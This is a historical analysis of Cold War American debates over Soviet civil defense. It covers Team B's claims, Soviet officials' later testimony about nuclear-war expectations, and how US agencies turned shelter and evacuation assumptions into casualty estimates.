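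Pipes made the same charge in public. In an interview with the broadcaster WGBH (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Richard Pipes, 1986*, 1986), he said that Americans had treated it as a scientific axiom that nuclear weapons were useless for anything but deterrence, and had presumed without deep thought that the Russians agreed. He also summed up his paper for the Committee on the Present Danger as an argument that the Soviet Union sought global hegemony through combined military, political and economic means. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) defends the critique on the ground that American analysts still make some of the same mistakes.

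Mirror-imaging is a real error, but warning against it only removes a bad reason for thinking that Soviet leaders accepted their vulnerability. To show that Soviet leaders rejected it, the critics needed positive evidence, and they offered three kinds.

The critics used Soviet military writing as evidence. Nitze quoted the claim, from a 1975 article in the journal *Communist of the Armed Forces*, that war remained a continuation of policy even with nuclear missiles. The CIA had a better source. *Civil Defense in a Missile/Nuclear War* (1976) is its translation, circulated that June, of a piece that Marshal Chuykov, then head of Soviet civil defense, published in 1965 in a secret Ministry of Defense collection. Chuykov was writing for fellow officers, with no foreign audience to impress, and he stressed the strategic importance of civil defense. But he was also explaining to the rest of the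 military why his own organization mattered, so one would expect him to write this whether or not the party leadership agreed.

American critics inferred a strategy partly from the program's timing. Team B dated the new emphasis on civil defense to about 1970 and 1971, when Soviet leaders could foresee a treaty limiting missile defenses. It supposed that Moscow expected to lose a race in interceptors because of American technology, but to win a race in shelters because of its central control and disciplined population. Soviet spending on offensive strategic forces had also jumped in 1970, to twice its 1965 level. A May 1977 study, whose abstract appears in The Black Vault's *Cold War Preparation and Survival*, linked a marked increase in preparations to the 1972 agreements and to a wish to defeat assured destruction.

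The dates don't fit this account well. Team B itself traced the shelters for industrial workers to the late 1960s and cited Brezhnev's praise of civil defense at the 1966 party congress, three years before the arms talks began. If the treaty had been the motive, construction should have sped up once the treaty took effect, but it leveled off in the mid-1970s. A government that had given up interceptors might also want more shelters simply because it had no other protection.

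The critics' main evidence was the Soviet civil defense program itself. Team B called the importance that Moscow attached to it "an unmistakable clue" to Soviet doctrine on nuclear war. In this view, a government that accepted mutual assured destruction would not bother with shelters. The reasoning was circular, because the critics inferred a war-fighting doctrine partly from the shelters, then used that doctrine to interpret the shelters as preparation for fighting a war.

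Garthoff, a specialist on Soviet policy who had worked on the first SALT talks, found a similar leap in Goure's book. Goure wrote that according to Soviet doctrine a preemptive strike, active defenses and civil defense would together "assure" the country's survival. He supported this by quoting General Altunin, who had said that the armed forces had the "objective" of preventing strikes on the rear, and that civil defense would see to the "maximum weakening" of the enemy's blow. Garthoff observed that aiming to prevent strikes and weakening the enemy's blow do not assure survival. Goure also admitted that nobody could assess how well the system would perform in war.

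Garthoff listed other reasons why a government might keep paying for civil defense, including inertia, bureaucratic politics and the possibility of war with China. Senator William Proxmire, who presided over the 1976 hearing, asked why the Soviet program suddenly seemed significant when it had been substantial since the Second World War. He wondered whether it worried Americans only because their own government had begun to plan for limited nuclear war. He also raised another possible reason for the program, asking whether the Soviets were willing to wage such a war or merely feared that American strength made one unavoidable.

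Soviet leaders may have believed in their civil defense, but the shelters were compatible with several beliefs, and the critics assumed the most threatening one. Only later interviews and archives could test that assumption. Supporters of American civil defense objected when others interpreted shelters this way. The Heritage Foundation's *The New Case for Civil Defense* complained that believers in mutual assured destruction saw any attempt to protect a population as a sign of preparation for a first strike, as though only an aggressor would want to be less vulnerable.

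### From confidence to boldness

Few of the alarmed writers predicted that the Soviet Union would launch a nuclear war out of the blue. Nitze thought that Soviet leaders would not want to start one even with a war-winning capability, and expected them to exploit their advantage through political pressure or limited military action. *The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter of the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, describes the worst case he had in mind. Soviet missiles would destroy American forces while sparing most civilians, and Moscow would then tell the president to surrender or die. The president could still strike back with submarines and bombers, but the Soviet population would be under cover, while Americans would be exposed to further Soviet strikes.

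In this scenario, civil defense matters before anyone fires, because if both governments can foresee how a nuclear exchange would end, the weaker one backs down early. Team B expected the danger to peak between about 1980 and 1983. According to Gadecki (1977) in *U.S. Defense*, Pipes told Harvard students over dinner that the Soviets would surpass the Americans in almost all aspects of nuclear arms development by 1981 or 1982.

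Team B cited the Soviet threat to intervene in the Middle East in October 1973 and Soviet support for one side in Angola's civil war as evidence that Soviet leaders were already growing bolder. It did not describe any role for civil defense in either case. The team explained the long record of Soviet caution by arguing that Soviet leaders were careful when they judged the balance of forces to be unfavorable and would act once it improved. This made its theory hard to test, because both boldness and caution would confirm it.

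The Cuban missile crisis is a more useful case, and Nitze's recollection of it weakens his argument. He recalled that American leaders in 1962 considered the likely result of a nuclear exchange "only in more general terms" and paid more attention to their control of the surrounding sea and their conventional strength in the area. So the side with the nuclear advantage had not based its decisions on how many people would survive. Nitze argued that the Soviets drew the opposite lesson from the crisis, but he inferred this from their later missile programs.

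Evacuation was also awkward as a means of coercion because it would be visible. Weinstein noted that it would provoke an American alert, which would increase the damage American forces could do. A Soviet leader would have to choose between a surprise attack with his people at home and an attack on a fully alerted enemy with his people in the countryside. Official estimators had made a similar point, and Team B listed it among the estimators' reasons for neglecting the subject but did not answer it. The critics' best available reply was that Moscow was building shelters to reduce the warning it needed, but those shelters had room for only a small share of city dwellers.

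Kahn told the hearing that preparations for evacuation made some paths to war more likely and others less likely, and that any statement about the overall effect depended on many assumptions. That caution applies equally to the CIA's judgment that the program would not embolden Moscow.

### Three positions inside the Carter administration

Officials with access to the secret evidence disagreed just as sharply. PRM-32 went to a cabinet-level meeting on August 3, 1978. In *Memorandum From Samuel Huntington of the National Security Council Staff*, Huntington told the president's national security adviser that the basic facts about the Soviet program came from the interagency memorandum, and that their meaning was "highly contentious". The summary attached to his memo sets out three positions on whether civil defense affects deterrence.

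Some analysts held that civil defense shifts the balance. They argued that defenses count along with weapons, and that an opponent weighing the costs of war will consider how many of his people would survive and how quickly the country could recover. They also reasoned that a government that cannot protect its population will hesitate to act, so a large Soviet advantage would undercut American confidence in a crisis and encourage Moscow to take risks. At the extreme, the Soviet Union might be able to coerce the United States. Their argument was the same as that of Nitze and Team B, put in official language, and it rested on the same untested steps.

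Others answered that civil defense has no effect on crisis decisions. They thought that, without missile defenses, the destruction would be so great that the number of people saved would hardly affect a leader's estimate of losses and risks. They saw no demonstrated link between the number of survivors and national recovery. They also argued that civil defense had not decided any past crisis or made any American leader more or less willing to act. This record was their best evidence, but it was short, and it included no crisis in which one side had evacuated its cities or the Soviet Union had long matched American nuclear strength.

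A third group considered civil defense dangerous because leaders might overrate its ability to limit destruction and so accept greater risks of nuclear conflict. Like those alarmed by the Soviet program, this group feared that confidence would make leaders reckless, but it worried that the confidence would be misplaced. The argument applied to Washington as much as to Moscow. Its supporters warned that "unrealistic claims for the effectiveness of civil defense" could, at the extreme, do more harm to stability than a civil defense program itself.

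That warning applied to the American debate. A critic who repeated the Soviet manual's figure of 3 or 4 percent to prove that Moscow was confident also gave the figure undeserved authority. Soviet officials could read *Foreign Affairs* and see a former American deputy secretary of defense taking their manual seriously, which might strengthen their belief in it or lessen their doubts.

The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency objected that PRM-32 assumed Soviet civil defense would work as planned. Huntington conceded that this was true on some issues. He replied that the study's results on protecting the population covered several warning times. He added that "everyone is guessing" about the destruction a nuclear war would cause, so modest protection that might work was better than none. Officials who thought civil defense useless called the study's survival tables dangerous, because a reader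 could conclude from them that a government could limit its losses in a nuclear war.

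## What Soviet leaders believed about surviving a nuclear war

American critics knew what Soviet officials said publicly about nuclear war and part of what the General Staff planned, but they inferred how party leaders privately expected such a war to end. After 1990 it became possible to ask people who had done the planning.

John Hines, a former Army officer who had spent about nine years among government analysts in Washington, began interviewing officials in Moscow that year. The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment paid for the work, which produced the two-volume study *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995). Hines's parallel doctoral thesis, *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (1995), printed interviews with 22 Soviet officers, officials and analysts.

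Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, who led the General Staff from 1984 to 1988, gave two interviews before he killed himself. Iurii Mozzhorin had run the missile industry's main research institute for 30 years, and Vitalii Tsygichko had modeled war in Europe for military intelligence. The fullest testimony came from General Andrian Danilevich, who advised the chief of the General Staff on doctrine. In the mid-1970s he headed the group that wrote the staff's three-volume work on strategy, which had the force of a directive.

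### Claims, plans and expectations

Tsygichko told Hines that the Soviet Union needed, for ideological reasons, to keep up the official belief that it could win a nuclear war. He called the idea "theoretical". The General Staff never worked out a definition of victory. Its planners calculated how much damage they could do to the enemy and hoped that some "pockets" of civilization would survive at home.

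Soviet commanders still planned seriously for nuclear war. In the 1960s they relied on preemption, striking an enemy who was preparing to launch before he could do so. They thought too few of their missiles would survive an American strike, and they remembered the German surprise attack of June 1941. Marshal Andrei Grechko, the defense minister from 1967 to 1976, reportedly objected that retaliation meant waiting to be struck on the head. By the mid-1970s Soviet forces could also launch on warning of an attack, and they were preparing to retaliate after absorbing one. Some experts doubted they could retaliate. Aleksei Kalashnikov, who had headed the missile forces' science committee, calculated that after a full-scale attack the Soviet Union could launch only 2 percent of its missiles. The missile forces' own institute estimated 10 percent.

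A military that expected to lose most of its missiles in a first strike had reason to build shelters even if it had no hope of winning. Nearly all the Soviet witnesses said they had believed the United States was preparing to strike first. Hines therefore took the hardened shelters as a sign of pessimism, that Soviet leaders doubted they could preempt an attack and expected to have to ride one out.

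The evidence of what leaders expected begins in June 1968, when Mozzhorin presented his institute's modeling to a scientific council of the Defense Ministry, with Grechko present. The modeling showed that the Soviet Union could not win a nuclear war whether it struck first or second.

In 1972 the military showed Leonid Brezhnev, Prime Minister Alexei Kosygin and Grechko the results of a simulated American first strike. In the simulation, the strike killed 80 million Soviet citizens, almost a third of the population, and destroyed 85 percent of the country's industrial capacity. The civil defense manual that Nitze cited gave casualties of 3 to 4 percent, presumably for a population that had time to follow its instructions. The officers then gave Brezhnev a button and asked him to authorize a retaliatory strike. Danilevich, who was there, recalled that Brezhnev was pale and sweating, that his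 hand trembled, and that he asked Grechko several times, "this is definitely an exercise?" By Danilevich's account, the political leaders took part in no other exercise involving nuclear weapons through 1990.

By 1981 the General Staff had concluded that using nuclear weapons in Europe would be catastrophic and would hinder its own operations. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) introduces the Pentagon study that the National Security Archive obtained and published that year. The introduction describes Soviet models of such a war, in which attacks on every NATO airfield would have spread contamination across Eastern Europe and into Soviet territory. The 1981 conclusion concerned the battlefield in Europe and did not address how many Soviet citizens would survive an intercontinental war.

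### Where the witnesses disagreed

Burr and Savranskaya write that nobody in the Soviet leadership believed a nuclear war was survivable, although Soviet ideology held that it was. Danilevich said the leaders understood that such a war would be a catastrophe, but he admitted that Moscow had accepted the possibility of survival until the early 1980s.

He also explained how people could go on believing it. The military never circulated the results of the 1972 study, and analysts added coefficients to later models that lowered the predicted damage, for instance by assuming that some American warheads would miss or fail to explode. The purpose was to maintain morale. An officer who saw only the later models could have sincerely believed that the country would survive.

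Tsygichko's testimony supports both sides of the American argument. He thought the political leaders would probably have negotiated to prevent a nuclear war. But he also noted that the high command had spent enormous amounts on shelters, food stocks and other preparations, even though scientists had pointed out that fallout would destroy whatever life remained. He concluded that the leaders were prepared to enter a nuclear war under certain circumstances. This insider's conclusion is close to Team B's view, but he reached it as the Americans did, by inferring people's beliefs from the shelters they paid for.

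The leaders also held different views. Kosygin was so opposed to preemption that, according to Soviet witnesses, he forbade people even to discuss it. General Igor Illarionov, an aide to Grechko's successor, Dmitrii Ustinov, concluded that Grechko did not really believe in retaliation. Grechko had limited the hardening of missile silos and canceled a mobile missile program in 1968, and both decisions made sense only for a force that would fire first. He was therefore the Soviet leader who best fitted the critics' description, though he had heard Mozzhorin say that a first strike could not win. He was also defense minister in the years when much of the critics' evidence accumulated.

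### How far to trust the testimony

The Soviet witnesses Hines interviewed were speaking after their side had lost the Cold War, or was plainly losing it. Reagan and Gorbachev had jointly declared in 1985 that nobody could win a nuclear war, which gave retired generals a strong motive to remember having always thought so. Hines acknowledged that memories are selective and colored by loyalty to an institution. He asked the witnesses the same questions where he could, tried to keep them from influencing one another, and interviewed several of them again over a period of years.

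Even so, the witnesses contradicted one another on matters of fact. Soviet engineers designed missiles to transmit launch orders to the rest of the force if an attack cut off normal communications. Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defense industry, recalled that these missiles were in service by the mid-to-late 1970s. But in a table of Soviet missiles that Podvig compiled from Kataev's own papers, they first appear in 1984. The witnesses also disagreed about whether the Soviet Union had ever deployed an automatic trigger for them, known as the Dead Hand. Kataev and another witness said it had, but Danilevich said it had not, as did Viktor Surikov, who claimed to have worked on the design.

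The best-known stories each come from a single witness. Hines heard about the 1968 presentation from Mozzhorin, who gave it, and about Brezhnev's trembling hand and the 1981 conclusion from Danilevich. None of the 22 had sat on the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, and none came from the civil defense staffs. The closest to civil defense was General Grigorii Krivosheev, who headed the General Staff directorate responsible for mobilization. Hines asked mainly about missiles and strategy, so civil defense came up only in passing.

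The testimony also deserves to be taken seriously because the witnesses admitted discreditable things that people trying to clean up the record would be unlikely to volunteer. They said that the Soviet Union had sought superiority in nuclear weapons, that the military never fully gave up preemption, and that officials had suppressed studies of the likely damage.

Some written evidence also dates from the period. An Afghan colonel who attended the General Staff academy in Moscow from 1973 to 1975 copied out its lectures and later gave them to the United States. The lecturers were training officers to fight a nuclear war if deterrence failed, but they showed little confidence in winning one. Podvig argued that the interviews needed support from documents, and he found supporting evidence in the missile program's records. Soviet designers had put most of their effort into missiles that could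 survive an attack and still launch, and in the late 1970s the government chose not to deploy guided warheads that would have made a first strike more effective. These records do not directly cover shelters, but they do not fit a leadership preparing to start and win a nuclear war.

### Why the leadership kept paying

Even if Soviet leaders expected a nuclear war to ruin their country, they had other reasons to spend money on civil defense. The CIA cited the country's experience in the Second World War and its tradition of defending the homeland. Hines's witnesses said the memory of June 1941 influenced all Soviet strategic planning. A government that had suffered terribly from one surprise attack could want shelters without having a theory of how to win a nuclear war.

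Edward Geist, working from Soviet archives, attributed the civil defense program mainly to institutional interests and inertia. The same habits appear in the interviews about the arms industry. Hines described Brezhnev as avoiding any decision that would offend a powerful group. At one point the country was developing 12 types of intercontinental missile at once, and factories kept producing obsolete tanks alongside newer ones. Andrew Marshall, who headed the Office of Net Assessment, was not persuaded that industry had so much influence over the size of the missile force. Shelter builders also had far less influence than missile makers, so the comparison with civil defense is loose. But the civil defense program had a large permanent staff under a deputy minister of defense, and Brezhnev rarely closed anything down.

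Civil defense also reassured the public. In 1978 the CIA observed that the program let the leadership show concern for the people and made its warnings about foreign enemies more believable. If the government had abandoned the program, it would have had to tell citizens that it could not protect them and contradict its claim that socialism would survive a nuclear war.

Military staffs also have to make plans they may not believe in. According to Burr and Savranskaya, the General Staff saw little use for nuclear weapons in combat in Europe, but the Kremlin ordered it to plan for using them. The officers never produced detailed plans. Harold Brown, President Carter's secretary of defense, told Hines he thought senior Soviet officers did not really expect their country to survive a nuclear war but still tried to improve its chances.

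### The American judgments of 1978 and 1986

American intelligence analysts had to judge Soviet confidence without this testimony. In 1978 the CIA concluded that Soviet leaders almost certainly believed civil defense would improve the country's chances of survival and their ability to conduct military operations. It also concluded that they "cannot have confidence" in how much protection civil defense would give, and that the program would not "embolden" them to run a higher risk of nuclear attack.

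The analysts based this on the many uncertainties of a nuclear exchange and cited no Soviet leader who had expressed doubts. Team B would have called this mirror-imaging, since the analysts assumed that Soviet leaders would see the same uncertainties they did. The later interviews suggest the analysts were right, but they could not have known it in 1978.

By 1986 the CIA attributed more confidence to Moscow. It thought Soviet leaders saw the civil defense program as credible, as an advantage over the United States, and as a significant factor in the strategic balance. It cited 35 years of steady investment, which continued even when budgets were tight. It also noted that Soviet officials played the program down to Westerners while publications at home kept stressing its importance. Even so, it judged that Soviet leaders in a crisis would base their decisions on many other factors, and that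 they probably had many doubts about whether their plans would work.

The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research dissented. It saw no indication that Soviet leaders thought civil defense could produce a satisfactory outcome in a war or made more than a "marginal contribution" to their strength relative to the United States. The bureau had taken a similar position ten years earlier, when it refused to describe Soviet aims as "war-winning" in the 1976 estimate of Soviet strategic forces. The intelligence branches of the Army, Navy and Air Force took a more alarmed view than that estimate's main text.

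The two sides in 1986 were closer than they appear. The United States had very little civil defense, so almost any Soviet program would count as an advantage, and the two sides were disagreeing about the size of that advantage. Two other findings in the same document favor the dissenters. The Soviet Union was spending less than 1 percent of its defense budget on the parts of the program that the CIA could price. The analysts also found no new civil defense measures in response to the worsening of relations with the United States after 1980, although they warned that limited reporting might explain this. If Soviet leaders had thought that shelters could decide the outcome of a war, they would have had reason to build more of them in those years.

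American analysts also knew that they were guessing about Soviet leaders' beliefs. *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984), an assessment of Soviet research on the severe cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, conceded that the leaders' private views on the subject "are not known."

### Team B in retrospect

Team B was right about several things that its opponents had doubted. Hines agreed with it that Soviet strategists saw no conflict between deterring a war and preparing to fight one. Danilevich told him that the Soviet Union never considered its own vulnerability desirable. In Danilevich's view, assured destruction was only a theoretical conclusion, because no one could guarantee that a retaliatory strike would be launched or would do the planned damage. Soviet leaders also wanted superiority, and would probably have kept building missiles even if the United States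 had stopped.

Hines thought that a few of the American specialists who argued against the alarm made too much of Soviet acceptance of mutual deterrence. He noted that Garthoff had relied on published sources and on conversations with Soviet diplomats during the SALT talks. The diplomats used a Russian word for deterrence to describe their own policy, but the military experts instead spoke of "not allowing" the United States to think that it could attack without suffering a devastating reply, or to feel secure enough to impose its will in Europe. Soviet officers feared that American leaders would feel too secure, much as the Americans alarmed by Soviet civil defense feared that Soviet leaders would feel safe behind their shelters.

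Team B wrongly claimed that Soviet leaders thought they could fight and win a nuclear war. Hines concluded that only a small but vocal group of American analysts had believed that Moscow was willing to start such a war and expected a meaningful victory, and that this group was mistaken.

Team B also made American estimates of Soviet missile accuracy worse. Before 1976, American intelligence thought the first Soviet missiles with multiple warheads would typically land within 470 meters of their targets. After Team B challenged this figure, official estimates generally assumed about 400 meters. The Soviet records that Podvig used give 650 to 700 meters, so the original estimate had already overstated the missiles' accuracy.

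Opinions of the Team B exercise still divide along political lines. *Killing Détente* (1998), Anne Hessing Cahn's history of it, is subtitled *The Right Attacks the CIA*. Defenders of the exercise, such as the National Institute for Public Policy, still stress its warning against mirror-imaging, the assumption that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. Soviet officers did think differently from Americans about vulnerability and striking first. But Team B assumed the difference was that they were more confident, while most of the later testimony describes men who feared an American attack and were unsure they could retaliate.

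The critics were also right that Soviet planners took war survival seriously, above all for the leadership, as the deep bunkers under Moscow later confirmed. Hines thought such shelters reflected the "vain hope" of Politburo members that they could preserve their own lives and power. A more alarming interpretation is still possible, since a government that survived the destruction of its cities could continue to direct a war. But there were so few shelter places for anyone else that the bunkers are better evidence that Soviet leaders hoped to save the government than that they expected to save the population.

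## How shelters and evacuation were turned into casualty estimates

Neither government could know how many Soviet lives civil defense would save, but American analysts tried to estimate it. In the late 1970s the intelligence agencies, the Pentagon and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) each simulated a nuclear war. Their estimates of Soviet deaths ranged from 5 million to 100 million. Most of the difference came from their assumptions about which weapons would reach their targets, where people would be and how well they would be protected.

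### From a target list to a death toll

The analysts began with a list of Soviet targets. In most of the studies, the Americans attacked military bases and industry, not people as such, and civilians died because they lived nearby. OTA reviewed the government's calculations for its 1979 study and found that analysts first chose a level of damage, usually 70 to 90 percent of the value of the industry under attack, and then worked out where the warheads had to land.

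The next step was to decide which American weapons would survive. The studies assumed that a Soviet first strike had destroyed most of the land-based missiles, so retaliation came mainly from submarines and bombers. OTA gives the Poseidon submarine warheads a yield of 40 kilotons each, equivalent to 40,000 tons of TNT, while bombers carried weapons of 200 kilotons and about 1 megaton. The number of weapons available depended on how ready the forces were. On day-to-day alert, some submarines were in port and most bombers could not take off immediately. Planners called forces "generated" once a crisis had brought them to full readiness.

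Analysts then assigned the Soviet population to homes, shelters or the countryside. Their data recorded where people lived, not where they worked, so a model of an attack on factories could miss the workers inside. The Pentagon also had more detailed population data than ACDA, which helps explain why its casualty estimates for people who stayed in the cities were higher.

Analysts assigned each group a level of protection. For fallout, they used a protection factor, the number by which a shelter divides the outdoor radiation dose. Someone in a cellar with a factor of 10 gets a tenth of that dose. ACDA assumed a factor of 10 to 40 for evacuees who found shelter and 3 or 6 for those who did not.

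The last step was to count everyone whom blast, heat, radiation or fallout would kill, usually within 30 days.

### The official totals

Huntington's October 1977 National Security Council memorandum reported the interagency study's results for an attack with 2,200 American weapons on economic targets.

| Soviet preparation time | Deaths | Dead and injured |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2 hours | 50–70 million | 120 million |
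| Less than 24 hours | Over 50 million | Over 100 million |
| 2–3 days | 15–20 million | 50 million |
| Over 7 days | 5–10 million | 20 million |

Estimated casualties fall only slightly with the first day of preparation, then sharply with the second and third, when most city dwellers would have left. Even the best case gives 20 million casualties, at least twice the 8 to 10 million that American critics had taken from the Soviet manual.

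McNamara had estimated in 1967 that 400 warheads would kill over a third of the Soviet population. In this study, 2,200 warheads killed between a fifth and a little over a quarter, even with almost no preparation, probably partly because many of the later warheads were small and the planners aimed them at industry.

Huntington expected the study to leak, and thought that both "the alarmists and the relaxers" would find support in it. He listed the low death tolls after three and seven days among the findings likely to cause alarm. In his summary he warned that any projection was very uncertain, but he did not mention how ready the American forces in the calculation were.

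The figures for the injured are less reliable than those for the dead. In the row for two to three days, the injured outnumber the dead by about two to one. OTA found that in other studies of attacks on economic targets, the injured made up only 20 to 40 percent of all casualties. Most of the studies of attacks on the Soviet Union did not estimate injuries.

A year later the interagency review PRM-32 produced a higher estimate of 23 to 50 million immediate Soviet deaths, according to the summary that Huntington attached to his memorandum. This estimate assumed that 80 percent of the people in the target cities had already left. It may be higher partly because the American attack in PRM-32 covered military forces as well as cities and industry.

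ACDA published its own analysis in December 1978. According to OTA, evacuation might limit Soviet deaths to 25 to 35 million. About 50 million might die if the United States targeted the evacuees, and 70 to 85 million if it also used its reserve weapons and exploded them on the ground.

In 1986 the CIA and its partners estimated that at least 162 million people would be dead or injured with little or no civil defense, and at least 30 million if the Soviet Union had time to carry out its plans in full and then struck first.

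| Study | Soviet population | American attack | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interagency study, 1977 | Mostly evacuated, after 2–3 days | Economic targets | 15–20 million dead |
| PRM-32, 1978 | 80 percent evacuated | Military forces, cities and industry | 23–50 million dead |
| ACDA, 1978 | Evacuated | Evacuees not targeted | 25–35 million dead |
| ACDA, 1978 | Evacuated | Evacuees targeted | About 50 million dead |
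| ACDA, 1978 | Evacuated | Evacuees targeted, with reserve weapons and ground bursts | 70–85 million dead |
| Interagency update, 1986 | Little or no civil defense | Large retaliatory strike | At least 162 million dead and injured |
| Interagency update, 1986 | Fully sheltered and evacuated | Large retaliatory strike | At least 30 million dead and injured |

The 1986 estimate of 30 million casualties includes injuries, so it isn't directly comparable with PRM-32's 23 to 50 million deaths. If about half of those casualties died, the toll would be around 15 million, well below the PRM-32 range.

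The casualty estimates for both the best and worst cases were higher in 1986 than in 1977. The analysts had changed their model, counted deaths over six weeks instead of a month, and used new information about population and targeting. They also expected casualties to keep rising into the 1990s, because population growth and better American weapons would more than offset steady Soviet investment in new shelters.

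PRM-32 also compared the two countries, and its figures could easily add to the alarm. At the midpoints of his ranges, Huntington expected 85 percent of Soviet citizens and 50 percent of Americans to survive the immediate effects of a war in the mid-1980s. But these figures assumed that the Soviet population had evacuated and that most Americans had stayed at home. With both populations at home, the Soviet midpoint falls to 70 percent, which leaves 20 points of the 35-point difference. The summary attributed the difference mainly to the greater explosive power that Soviet weapons would deliver.

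### A worked example

A short formula reproduces the main features of these calculations:

Deaths = N × [(1 − e) × (s × d1 + (1 − s) × d2) + e × d3]

- N is the population of the cities.
- e is the share of that population evacuated before the attack.
- s is the share of those remaining who have a place in a blast shelter.
- d1, d2 and d3 are the death rates among people in shelters, people in the cities without shelter, and evacuees.

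The numbers in this example are illustrative, and no agency used exactly these. N is 100 million, about the number of people in Soviet cities of more than 100,000. The sheltered share, s, is 0.15, the middle of the CIA's range for shelter places. The CIA thought urban shelters would adequately protect 75 to 90 percent of their occupants from blast and other prompt effects, so 0.2 is a reasonable value for d1, the death rate in shelters. The value of d2, the death rate for people caught at home near the targets, is a guess of 0.7. The example uses two death rates for evacuees, 0.05 and 0.25.

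| Case | Deaths in the cities | Deaths among evacuees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shelters, no evacuation | 70 million | None | 70 million |
| Shelters, no evacuation | 62.5 million | None | 62.5 million |
| Shelters, 80 percent evacuated, d3 = 0.05 | 12.5 million | 4 million | 16.5 million |
| Shelters, 80 percent evacuated, d3 = 0.25 | 12.5 million | 20 million | 32.5 million |

Shelters alone save 7.5 million people, or about a tenth of those who would otherwise die. ACDA, the agency most doubtful of civil defense, thought blast shelters might cut deaths by a fifth, though the United States could cancel that gain by aiming more weapons at the cities.

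Evacuation saves another 30 to 46 million people, depending only on d3, the evacuees' death rate. Each percentage point added to that rate adds 800,000 deaths. With the lower rate, the example agrees with the interagency table, and with the higher rate it falls within the ranges of PRM-32 and ACDA. This agreement shows only that the assumptions are plausible, since many other combinations would produce the same totals.

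The formula treats s as fixed, although a real government could refill its shelters as people left. If the cities had 15 million places and only 20 million people stayed, three-quarters of them could be sheltered, and deaths in the cities would fall from 12.5 million to 6.5 million. Some experts thought the Soviet authorities would fill every shelter and evacuate everyone else, while others expected confusion to leave many people neither sheltered nor evacuated. In both cases, raising d3 from 0.05 to 0.25 would still add 16 million deaths.

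A single value for d2 also leaves out how much the death toll varies with the details of an attack. OTA studied attacks on one city, Detroit or Leningrad, and found that they could kill anywhere from 220,000 to 2.5 million people. The toll depended on factors including the size and number of the warheads, the height at which they exploded, the weather, and the time of day, since people would be in factories and offices during working hours and at home at night.

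### How well evacuees would be protected

Evacuees would be far from most explosions, so their main danger would be fallout. A warhead that explodes on or near the ground throws up earth that comes down as radioactive dust over a wide area. One that explodes high in the air spreads its blast further but leaves much less fallout nearby. The death rate among evacuees would therefore depend on how well they could dig shelters and how the United States attacked.

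In a Boeing study by T. K. Jones, the death estimates depended heavily on whether evacuees dug shelters. In one scenario, city residents walked for a day and spread out within about 30 miles. Jones estimated that an American attack would then kill about 4 percent of the Soviet population, or some 10 million people, if they dug simple shelters, and about 27 percent, or nearly 70 million, if they did not. If the Soviet Union carried out its evacuation plans in full, with people moving much farther, he estimated that 2 percent would die with hasty shelters and 8 percent without protection from fallout.

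*Influence of Civil Defense On Strategic Countervalue Fatalities* (Harvey, 1982), a study from an American weapons laboratory, found the same pattern for the United States. It modeled an attack with about 1,000 one-megaton weapons on American population centers. If everyone stayed home, at least 144 million people died, whatever kind of fallout shelter they had. If the cities were evacuated, 45 million died with essentially no shelter, 10 million with a protection factor of 10, and 4 million with a factor of 100.

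Most of the benefit came from the first, crude shelter, which supports those who thought a hurried evacuation could save a nation. But when Harvey raised the attack to 6,000 weapons, he estimated that 45 million evacuees would die even with a protection factor of 10. He also assumed that evacuees were spread evenly across the countryside, and noted that a more realistic distribution would produce more deaths.

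The experts could not agree on how many evacuees would find such shelter. In tests for the Oak Ridge National Laboratory, American families built adequate fallout shelters in 24 to 36 hours, and some analysts believed that Soviet evacuees could be very well protected after one or two weeks. ACDA assumed that between one-third and two-thirds of evacuees would have little protection. It calculated about 23 million Soviet deaths at the lower fraction and about 34 million at the higher.

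The Oak Ridge families showed that ordinary people can build a shelter when they have the necessary tools and instructions. Their success is weak evidence that tens of millions of people could do so at once, in frozen or muddy ground, after a long journey.

Estimates of Soviet deaths depended just as much on how the United States chose to detonate its weapons. The PRM-32 summary estimated that detonating them on or near the ground could kill another 15 million Soviet citizens through early fallout. Estimates of American deaths also depended on how Soviet weapons were detonated. OTA cites a 1977 Pentagon study that estimated 155 to 165 million American deaths if every Soviet weapon exploded on the ground and nobody took protective measures. The Pentagon's civil defense agency estimated 122 million for a similar attack with half the weapons exploding on the ground.

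According to OTA, an unpublished ACDA analysis estimated that an attack on Soviet missile silos alone would kill 3.7 million to 13.5 million Soviet people, depending on how the United States attacked. The analysis assumed the same protection for the population in every case.

ACDA's highest figures, 50 million and 70 to 85 million, were estimates of how many people the United States could kill if it set out to do so, whereas the interagency study estimated how many would die incidentally in a strike on the economy. OTA thought the United States would probably not strike concentrations of evacuees. But a Soviet leader deciding whether he could safely start a war would have had to consider both kinds of attack, since he could not be sure which targets an American president would choose after losing American cities.

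ACDA's casualty estimates were closer to those in PRM-32 than the language of the dispute suggested. Huntington wrote that ACDA dissented "vigorously from almost everything" in PRM-32. The PRM-32 summary estimated that 70 to 80 percent of Soviet citizens would survive if the United States targeted the evacuees, which implies 50 to 75 million dead, and ACDA's figures for the same case overlap with that range. Both analyses also found that evacuation would save many lives compared with staying in the cities. Besides doubting that the Soviet plans would work as written, ACDA mainly questioned whether saving tens of millions of people in the first month meant much if tens of millions of others died.

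### Evacuation as a warning

The CIA itself identified the largest flaw in the interagency calculation, which assumed that the Soviet Union might have a week or more to empty its cities while American forces stayed on day-to-day alert. The agency acknowledged in its public 1978 report that Soviet preparations could lead an opponent to raise the readiness of its forces. PRM-32 rested on a similar assumption. A declassified copy of its summary, the CIA's *Civil Defense Overview Report Summary*, specifies that the modeled American reply in 1978 came from "non-generated forces", meaning forces still on day-to-day alert.

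The CIA made the assumption to get a lower limit for Soviet casualties, and called the result a "worst case" for American retaliation. The calculation helps a planner judge whether the United States could still do enough damage if everything went wrong. It is misleading as a forecast, because the scenario most favorable to Moscow includes more than seven days of preparation, which also gives the Americans the most time to get ready.

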